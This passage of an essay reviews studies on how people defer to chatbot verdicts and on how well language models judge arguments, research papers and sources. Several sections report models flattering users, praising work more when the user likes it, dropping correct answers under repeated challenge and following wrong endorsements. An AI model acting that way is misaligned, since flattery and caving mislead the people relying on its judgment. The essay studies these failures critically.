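Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their confidence averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without access, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not reliably fall among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. This matters because people usually check things when they feel unsure.

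#### Pay and feedback

In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who received neither pay nor feedback. So people can catch many of these errors if they have a reason to try. Since the same participants got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

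Pay and feedback also raised accuracy on the one puzzle each participant answered without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group got 45.5% right, 19 points below its unaided score, compared with a gap of 12 points in the unpaid group. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles generally, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from a wrong chatbot answer.

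A 30-second time limit, tested separately, lowered accuracy but made little difference to how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. Personality and ability mattered more. Across the experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to.

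#### Is it a mistake to go along?

Shaw and Nave stress that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is better than you at a task can be the best policy. In their study, a participant who copied every answer from the chatbot would have got about half the puzzles right, slightly more than the 45.8% that people managed alone. Participants who had the chatbot got about 51% right overall. Following a source that is wrong half the time can be reasonable on these puzzles because they are designed so that people's own first answers are wrong about as often.

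In the experiments, people were poor at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, although a minute's arithmetic would have been enough to check. The results don't show that people should have ignored the chatbot, nor do they measure how often models are right about arguments.

A puzzle also differs from an argument in ways that could make people more or less likely to check a model's verdict. For example, checking the price of the ball takes a minute, while checking a claim about congestion charges and shops might take an afternoon. People who skip a one-minute check will probably skip a much longer one.

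On the other hand, people are unlikely to care what the ball costs, whereas a reader may have held views about road pricing for years that could make them resist a verdict they dislike. An essay can also be partly good, so the reader can move only part of the way toward the chatbot's verdict. The planted mistakes do resemble one situation that readers of arguments often face, in which the chatbot's wrong verdict matches their own first impression. If a reader finds the opening paragraph of the seventh post irritating and the chatbot then rates the post as weak, the reader has little reason to look further.

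### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reader who hasn't opened the seventh post can accept the model's verdict, reject it, or admit to not knowing whether the post is any good. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that last option in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got almost all of these questions wrong.

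In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a near-repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. When the researchers displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw no AI answer.

People with the AI answered more questions but got far fewer right. In the groups with no money at stake, those with the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, and those without it 27.5%. Some participants must have abandoned answers they knew or would have guessed. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 29.6.

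Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer. Those with the AI consulted it a little less and got more questions right than unpaid participants who had it, but they still rarely declined. In the experiment that reminded people of the payment before every question, those with the AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

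Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. That is true from the researchers' point of view, but the participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. It was reasonable for them to expect a correct answer, since chatbots are generally good at film trivia, and newer models that the researchers tried on the same questions were frequently right on all but the hardest. It is harder to defend how confident people became about details they couldn't remember and hadn't checked.

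The experiments don't show that people stop suspending judgment when an AI is usually right, or when the question is whether an essay is any good. But if the effect carries over to those cases, a reader who uses a chatbot would believe that the sixteen posts they never opened are weak, rather than simply knowing nothing about them.

### When the verdict suits the person asking

People who ask a model about an argument often hope for a particular verdict, whereas people in the puzzles and the film quiz had little reason to prefer one answer to another. In a study of 482 adults, Atamer and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident when an AI agreed with them but no less confident when it disagreed.

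Suppose a reader who supports the congestion charge asks about two posts, and the chatbot agrees with the reader on one and disagrees on the other. If the reader gave both verdicts equal weight, they would remain about as confident as before. If they behaved like the people in this study, they would grow more confident with every such pair of posts, even if the chatbot were perfectly balanced.

Agreement also affects how people rate the model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the version that treated their behaviour as justified rated themselves as more in the right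 than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

A companion experiment, in which 804 people read a dispute and a single AI response to it, produced similar results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version of the paper in *Science* under the same title, covering three experiments with 2,405 people. They again report that a single interaction with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right.

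People didn't seem to realise they were being flattered. Some used words like "objective" or "fair" to describe the flattering chatbot, about as often as others did for the critical one. Someone who believes a verdict is impartial has less reason to check it.

But the live experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one and did not include a neutral one. The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the person's actions as unjustified whatever they had done, so it was no more impartial than the flattering one. The difference in trust could therefore mean that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, less when it criticizes them, or both.

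#### The assistant that people liked least

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps separate these explanations because it included an ordinary chatbot. Naveed and Fain gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the objective persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, told two sycophantic personas to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and gave the baseline no special instructions.

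The researchers first ran the personas through standard tests. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge, so the instructions hadn't changed the model's general knowledge. But the personas differed widely in how often they agreed with a user who expressed an opinion. On one set of questions about contested views, the objective persona agreed with the user 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7%, and the strongly sycophantic persona 89.5%.

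The researchers also challenged the model's answers repeatedly to see whether it would abandon correct ones. In a both-sides test, they gave a model the same dispute once from each party's side and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. A model fails if it clears each party of fault when given that party's side. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment with people.

| Persona | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Disputes in which it cleared both parties | Discussions after which the user was less confident |
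|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% |

One of the tests resembled asking a model for a verdict on an argument. The personas gave feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user about the piece. When the user said they really liked the piece, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure was 65.2% for the objective persona, which had instructions to judge on the merits.

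Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They rated the objective persona 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

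The sycophantic personas didn't score significantly higher than the already agreeable baseline on any of these measures, but making the chatbot less agreeable lowered people's approval of it. This suggests that at least part of the difference in trust that Cheng and colleagues found arose because criticism lowered trust. It doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred errors, since Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests that the participants never saw. The objective persona may also have had a colder tone, and the researchers can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement.

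Its users did lose confidence in their opinions more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the baseline. This appears to contradict Atamer and colleagues, who found that disagreement didn't lower confidence. But Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the personas in the average change in confidence, and confidence rose overall. Both results can be true if disagreement lowers confidence in a minority of people and leaves most as confident as before.

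The finding about that minority is also fragile. Each persona had about 50 people with three discussions each, and the finding rests on comparing roughly 20 of those discussions with 5. The overall difference between personas narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. And people who talked to the strongly sycophantic persona lost confidence more often than those who talked to the baseline, which is hard to explain if disagreement was the cause.

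Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to the critical chatbot thought themselves less in the right than people who talked to the flattering one. The researchers measured this only after the conversation, so the result is not necessarily another contradiction. The flattering chatbot could have produced the whole difference by making people surer of themselves, as Atamer and colleagues would predict.

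The laptop experiments fit less well with the idea that people ignore unwelcome advice. Participants in the first study by Landes and colleagues rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Yet in the second study, people who read selfish advice changed their answers by 22 points on average, compared with 15 for those who read altruistic advice. Some of this difference may arise because people who start near the altruistic end of the scale have little room to become more altruistic. But the results suggest that people can think poorly of advice and still move towards it.

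Changing an answer about someone else's laptop is also easier than giving up an opinion of one's own. If the reader with the twenty posts supports the congestion charge and the seventh post attacks it, "badly argued" is a welcome verdict, and the reader can accept it without changing their mind. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Naveed and Fain recorded whether people check welcome verdicts less carefully than unwelcome ones. Finding out would require giving people wrong verdicts of both kinds and recording who opens the post.

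## How good are language models at judging arguments?

Shaw and Nave knew how often their chatbot was wrong because every puzzle had a right answer. Most arguments have no answer key, so if a chatbot calls the seventh post weak and a transport economist calls it strong, nobody can look up who is right. Arguments with a planted fallacy, like half of the comments in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, are an exception.

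Researchers usually compare a model's verdicts with people's. This measures accuracy only if the people are accurate, and people often disagree. If two experts give opposite verdicts on an argument, a model can match at most one of them. An agreement rate of 55% between a model and an expert could be poor or excellent, depending on how often two experts agree.

### Two law graduates and 180 pairs of arguments

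In law, two experts may hardly agree on which argument is more persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the judges had split. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of these arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case, and chose the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge.

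The graduates agreed on 100 of the 180 pairs, while two people choosing at random would agree on about 90. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.116. By a rough calculation, two people choosing at random would agree at least this often about one time in thirteen.

In the main experiment, 20 model set-ups decided the cases after reading one argument for each side. They included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The models ranked GPT-5.1's arguments first and consistently found GPT-4o's the least persuasive. Both graduates also ranked GPT-5.1's arguments first, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last. Suttle and Lillis take this difference as a sign that the models respond to some features of arguments that the graduates didn't consider important.

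That may be true, but the graduates' rankings are a weak standard. One graduate showed no statistically significant preference for or against any of the four writers. The graduates also compared arguments for the same side, while the models decided between opposing sides. GPT-4o was the oldest of the four writers, so the models may have been right about it.

Consistency is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a case has a right answer and a judge picks a different winner when the two sides swap places, one of the two verdicts is wrong. Swapping the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The large commercial models did best, at 11% to 18%. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, since those models gave their less common answer 3% to 11% of the time even with no arguments to read.

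The form of the conversation mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided each case without arguments, then received an argument for the other side. It changed its verdict in 11% to 18% of trials when it saw only the facts and the argument, but in 55% to 66% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict less often in the second situation, so not all models have this weakness.

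### Speeches, debates and short arguments

Averaging many people's ratings gives a steadier standard than asking two. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems had produced the rest, sometimes by stitching together arguments that people had written. The researchers then asked 23 models, all now outdated, to rate the speeches. The models included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B.

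Some of the models, including Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. Larger models also tended to rank the speeches more like the average rater did, although o3 did worse than one would expect from its general ability.

But the strong models were stricter than people. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert debaters about 4 on average, much as people did, but gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 about 1.5, nearly two points less than people did. The lower scores may be fairer, since GPT-2 could write smoothly without arguing well. Still, two judges who rank the twenty posts in the same order can disagree about how many are worth reading.

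De Wynter and Yuan's *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 51 debates, most of them between a person and a language model. Five professional annotators and four now-outdated models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1) scored the arguments and named a winner.

De Wynter and Yuan report near-chance agreement between models and people, but some of their own figures show better agreement. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.6 on whether a speaker's reasons were consistent and on whether they were relevant, while Phi-3.5 scored 0 on three of the questions. The annotators agreed closely with each other about the arguments (0.86) but much less about who had won (0.41).

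The models did badly even when the researchers checked only whether each model's verdicts agreed with its own scores. The side whose arguments get more points from a judge should usually win. It did in 73% of the people's verdicts, but in only 55% of the models' on average, and 35% of DeepSeek R1's. A reader who asked such a model for a breakdown and a verdict could easily have received a breakdown that favoured one side and a verdict for the other.

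The models also chose the second speaker 62% of the time, while people chose the two speakers about equally often and called 24% of the debates a draw. The second speaker was usually an AI, so the models may have favoured either whoever spoke second or the AI's arguments.

In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 models on 13,952 comparisons between 1,271 short arguments. The models chose the better argument or called a tie, judging separately on logic, persuasiveness and whether the argument helped to resolve the disagreement. The human verdicts came from crowdworkers rather than experts, and one person judged each pair. The models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Olmo 2 and Command R families, are again outdated.

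Llama-70B did best, matching the crowdworker 53% of the time. Random choice would have matched 36% of the time, and always giving the most common answer about 47%. Since nobody asked a second crowdworker, we can't tell how good 53% is. Llama-70B is about as good as a person if two crowdworkers would agree 55% of the time, but much worse if they would agree 80% of the time.

The researchers also ranked the arguments by fitting these comparisons to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength, γ. The chance that argument *i* beats argument *j* is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ), so an argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. Llama-70B's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the crowdworkers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Repeating the comparisons changed the language models' answers in under 8% of cases, so most of their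 disagreement with people wasn't random.

In some disputes, neither side is better. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five older models questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but they took sides much more often when they judged between two texts defending opposite answers, even though they could call a tie. These judgments may be right, since one text can make the better case on an open question. But a reader who sees "the first argument is stronger" may think the question has been settled.

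### New research papers

Academic conferences allow a larger test, because reviewers rate thousands of papers and the organisers decide which to accept. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The conference had rejected 100 of these papers, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, a greater honour.

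All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The median ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude were 6 out of 10 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones, the same as the human reviewers'. Gemini's were 8 and 6. Since 6 meant "marginally above the acceptance threshold", Gemini would have accepted at least half of the papers the conference rejected.

None of the models rated the papers chosen for talks significantly higher than those chosen for posters, while the human reviewers did. But the human reviewers had an advantage, because reviewers' ratings help conferences decide which papers get talks. So the models didn't reproduce the conference's preferences among good papers, but those preferences may be unreliable.

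Human reviewers disagree a lot. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 and found that one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of two others. Guo then asked current models to review some of these papers in November 2026, before the conference made its decisions.

On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for a third human. These advantages could be due to chance, but the margins of error suggest that the models are at worst slightly behind a third human. Guo will test the rankings against the conference's decisions after 16 December 2026.

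The models were far less reliable at deciding how many papers were good enough. Guo gave five successive versions of Claude Opus the same set of up to 24 papers and the same instructions.

| Reviewer | Share of ratings in favour of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

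Anthropic released all five versions between February and September 2026. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't eliminate the difference. Yet on a set of 57 papers, where they disagreed widely about how many to accept, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73.

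If the reader with the twenty posts asked a chatbot whether each one was strong, the number that passed could therefore depend mainly on the chatbot's version. The stricter models also rejected exceptional work. Guo included papers that had won awards at major conferences, and GPT-6 Astra rated 18 of the 20 it didn't recognise below the acceptance threshold.

#### Finding faults and weighing them

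Models seem better at finding faults than at deciding how much those faults matter. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol check the weaknesses that two versions of Claude Opus had listed, and it found that the papers' text supported 83% to 87% of them. The newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and the older one listed 12. Four leading models found the same discrepancy between the abstract of one award-winning paper and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 out of 4.

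In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human review for 48.6% of the papers. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was about 30%. GPT-5.2's criticisms were more often significant and well supported than those of the top-rated human reviewer, but less often correct.

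Models also miss many important concerns. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that reviews by a GPT model covered only 46% of 514 essential concerns that human reviewers had raised. An LLM judge still scored the GPT reviews well above the human ones, which is a reason for caution about any study that uses a model as the judge.

### When someone can check the answer

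Physicists can often settle a disagreement with a model by redoing the calculation. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems with answers that experts could verify. A leading expert would typically need up to a day to solve one. Since nobody had published the solutions, a model couldn't have memorised them.

GPT-6 Astra first scored nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The researchers then showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that Astra still judged the human answers to be mistaken, and that several of the physicists then found small errors in their own work. Astra's final score was 98%, and each problem cost under $3 on average.

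If the researchers had measured only agreement with the human solutions, they would have counted some of Astra's correct answers as errors. This problem isn't rare. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six sets of physics questions, in which faults in the questions or reference solutions accounted for 63% of the cases the experts examined. People may also be wrong when they disagree with models about arguments, but no one can show this by recalculating.

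Even in mathematics and physics, models disagree about solutions that nobody has verified. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) asked four models to assess attempted solutions to open problems. Eighteen of the problems were judged solved by at least one model, but only ten by all four.

### Does the skill carry over to ethics, policy and forecasts?

Some of language models' skill at checking technical work should carry over to arguments about policy. A model that can find a mistake in a physicist's calculation can probably find a contradiction or an arithmetic error in a post about congestion charges. A model with web search can also check whether the post misquotes a published figure.

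Judging an argument's overall strength is harder. One wrong step can invalidate a calculation, but nearly every policy argument has flaws, and a judge has to decide which ones matter. If a post misreports what happened to shops in one city but is right that the charge made buses much faster, two judges could find the same error and reasonably disagree about whether the post is still strong.

Developers also have less to train models on in ethics than in mathematics and physics, where they can reward answers that match a verified solution. In ethics, they have to rely largely on people's or other models' opinions of an answer, so a model may learn what its raters like instead of which arguments are good. Some arguments also depend on value judgments that logic alone can't settle, such as whether cleaner air matters more than the freedom to drive.

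Sous (2026), who worked on the audit of physics questions, argues in *Is Physics Dead?* that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter. The same research team tried AI agents on open problems and found that the agents made considerably less progress in physics than in mathematics. Huxiu points to quantum gravity, where AI can produce self-consistent theories that no feasible experiment can test.

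Forecasts offer the best chance to test how well a model judges arguments, because their outcomes eventually become known. Researchers could give a model opposing arguments about hundreds of future events, record which side it found stronger, and later compare its choices with what happened. They would also need to record the model's own forecasts before it read the arguments. Otherwise it could score well just by knowing which events were likely, without judging the arguments. A single failed forecast wouldn't prove that an argument was bad, but over hundreds of events, the side a good judge found stronger should be right more often than its earlier forecasts would predict.

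Researchers could test models on policy arguments by planting a serious flaw in one copy of an essay and making a harmless change of similar length in another. A good judge should lower its verdict only on the flawed copy. Guo cites an early experiment of this kind by Liu and Shah (2023), in which GPT-4 found the planted errors in 7 of 13 short papers. That model is long outdated, and a judge that finds an error must also change its verdict by a sensible amount.

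Ethics has no answer key, but researchers could borrow from the example of the physicists who rechecked their work and admitted their mistakes. They could show a model's objections to people who already accept an argument's conclusion and ask whether the objections are right. If supporters of a congestion charge often agreed with the model's objections to posts defending it, and opponents often agreed with its objections to posts attacking it, that would be good evidence that the model finds real flaws. The two sides might still disagree about how much those flaws matter.

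## How much does the verdict change with the name attached to the argument?

A reader who copies the seventh post into a chatbot usually copies the author's name too, and perhaps a line saying the author teaches economics at a famous university. If the chatbot calls the post strong, the reader could check whether the name helped by pasting the same post under a different name, then with no name, and comparing the answers.

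To measure how a name affects a model's verdict, researchers keep the text fixed, change only the source label, and compare the verdicts with those from a blind evaluation. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending out CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Since a model's answers also vary by chance, researchers need many repetitions or many texts before they can attribute a difference to the label.

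### One statement under ten labels

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including pandemic lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to a language model, or to one of the four models by name.

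With no source given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. When the source was given as "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell the most in DeepSeek Reasoner, developed by a Chinese company, by 6.2 points out of 100 across all topics and 24.4 points on international relations. On that topic, it fell by 14.2 points in Grok 2 and 2.6 in o3-mini.

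Some individual ratings changed far more. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale chose these cases as illustrations, and most ratings moved much less.

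DeepSeek Reasoner's explanation for its 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's explanation was that the healthcare statement didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale think the models infer what someone from a given country is supposed to believe, then mark the statement down for departing from it. If so, the models were rating whether such a person would make the statement rather than whether it was right.

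These ratings measure agreement with a statement, not the quality of an argument. Because the blind scores were already high, a label could lower a rating much more than it could raise one.

### Written by a person or by a machine

Labels that only distinguish people from machines had much less effect in the same experiment. Attributing a statement to "an LLM" or to "a person" moved each model's average agreement by less than one point from its blind rating. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues found that the three newer models they tested rated the logic of comments about the same under human and AI labels.

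In the most recent test, *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) took four of his own unpublished documents, including an overview of junior chess in Wales, and asked three models released that year to mark the writing out of 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Each model marked each version 152 times. On average, a filename naming an AI lowered the mark by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A Chinese surname lowered the mark by at most about 0.05 points compared with "Sergey".

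The effects on some documents were larger than these averages. On an extract from a popular book, Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings under the best and worst filenames were 0.85 points apart, nearly half the gap between that model's highest-rated and lowest-rated documents. The direction also varied, with Gemini 4 Argon favouring "Chen" over "Sergey" on one document and "Sergey" over "Chen" on another, so a reader can't correct for the label by a fixed amount. Popov asked about writing quality and told the models to return only a number, so the results may differ for a model that thinks through an argument before rating it.

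Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that language models strongly preferred passages labeled as human-written. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and paired each with an imitation by GPT-4. They then asked which passage better matched the intended style. Thirteen models, now outdated, chose the GPT-4 version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% with swapped labels. Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for 556 people.

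The effect was about as large when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's fame probably doesn't explain it. One pair allowed an objective check because the style required a text without the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine. Models chose that attempt 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% when it was credited to a human. People were less likely to choose it when it was credited to a human, though only about 30 people judged it in each condition.

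The task probably explains much of the difference between these results. Nahar and colleagues had models rate one comment at a time for logic, while Haverals and Martin had them choose, as a matter of taste, between two labeled passages. The models had no overall preference between the passages without labels, so a slight preference for human authors could settle many of the choices. Similarly, if a reader ranks posts by score and two posts would get 6.0 and 6.1 without names, a shift of 0.2 points is enough to reverse their order.

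### When an expert endorses the wrong answer

A reader might also tell the chatbot what someone other than the author thought of a post, such as "An economist I know says this is wrong." Experiments on such endorsements have used questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often a model follows a wrong endorsement.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 small open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added one line saying that someone thought the answer was, for instance, B, and varied that person's expertise across four levels. The clearest results came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. With no endorsement, it got 54.3% right. That fell to 52.4% when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and to 18.7% when a board-certified physician did. The model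 also became more confident, putting more of its probability on a single option than it had with no endorsement.

The researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without letting it write out any reasoning. This severely handicaps models designed to reason before they answer, so the size of the effect may differ in current chatbots.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four larger models yes-or-no questions and told them that nine domain experts, nine friends or nine other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was wrong about half the time.

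| Type of question | Correct with no advice | Matched nine experts who were wrong | Matched nine other models that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 88–90% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 89–96% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 62–87% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Some of these matches would have happened without the advice. The models got about 11% of the reading questions wrong when they had no advice, and a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always matches wrong advice. By this rough estimate, the other models' advice raised the error rate on those questions by about 5 percentage points, and the experts' advice by about 25.

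Bajaj and Tiganj then showed models conflicting answers from one human and one other language model. The models seldom changed their original answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. When the human was a friend, they moved towards the friend only 28% to 40% of the time, and otherwise sided with the other language model. So expertise seems to sway them, since being human gave the friend no advantage. The experiment didn't include an AI described as an expert, which would have been the natural comparison.

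### The same paper from a different university

Research papers come with authors, universities and publication records, and are long enough to contain real arguments. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini assess ten papers from a leading scientific journal under invented author names attached to four universities, producing about 400,000 outputs. When a paper was attributed to a less prestigious university, the model, acting as a reviewer, recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often, on a base of 6.7%. Its quality scores fell by only 0.6%.

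Howell and colleagues infer that prestige affects the decision through something other than perceived quality. The figures don't establish this, because a tiny drop in perceived quality can be enough to get a borderline paper rejected. The researchers also found that naming any author cut rejections from 6.7% to 5.0%, but that comparison is less secure because only 500 of the outputs were blind.

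After the researchers removed the names from the ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still identified who had written six of them, so they had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, ran a larger test with nine models and 252 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. They attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and compared the ratings.

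The first was the whole number the model printed. The second was the average of all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each before printing one. Suppose that under one affiliation the model gives 6 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40%, and under another it gives them 55% and 45%. It prints 6 both times, but the weighted average, Σ *r* × P(*r*), is 6.40 under the first affiliation and 6.45 under the second.

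For accepted papers, the model Ministral 8B printed the same rating in 94.2% of comparisons between a stronger and a weaker university. The stronger university got the higher rating in 4.3% and the weaker one in 1.5%. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues used the underlying probabilities instead, the stronger university came out ahead in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. They call this a hidden bias. It is certainly consistent, but these percentages don't show that it is large, because they count any lead, even 0.01, as a win.

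Other models' preferences were visible in the printed ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the stronger university higher in 25.2% of comparisons and the weaker one higher in 7.4%. One of its reviews listed a University of Lagos affiliation as a minor concern because it might mean limited resources. Another model wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." All nine models also gave the higher rating more often to an author with 100 publications in top venues than to one with none.

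In a 2025 version of the paper, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also estimated how many decisions would change. They set each model's acceptance threshold from its ratings without author details, then added an affiliation. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding a stronger university turned rejection into acceptance for 16.7% of papers, compared with 10.3% for a weaker one. Adding a weaker university turned acceptance into rejection for 17.5%, compared with 10.3% for a stronger one. Since both kinds of affiliation changed decisions in both directions, the fair measure of prestige's effect is the gap between them, about 6 or 7 percentage points.

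Not every audit finds an effect. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average score of 7.43 with no author named, 7.44 with a prestigious author and 7.38 with an obscure one, and that prestige didn't affect how many errors the model found. A second model, Pixtral-Large, showed the same pattern. The models in all these reviewing studies are now old, and their results vary too much for us to assume that a current model has the bias or lacks it.

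### Choosing one paper out of ten

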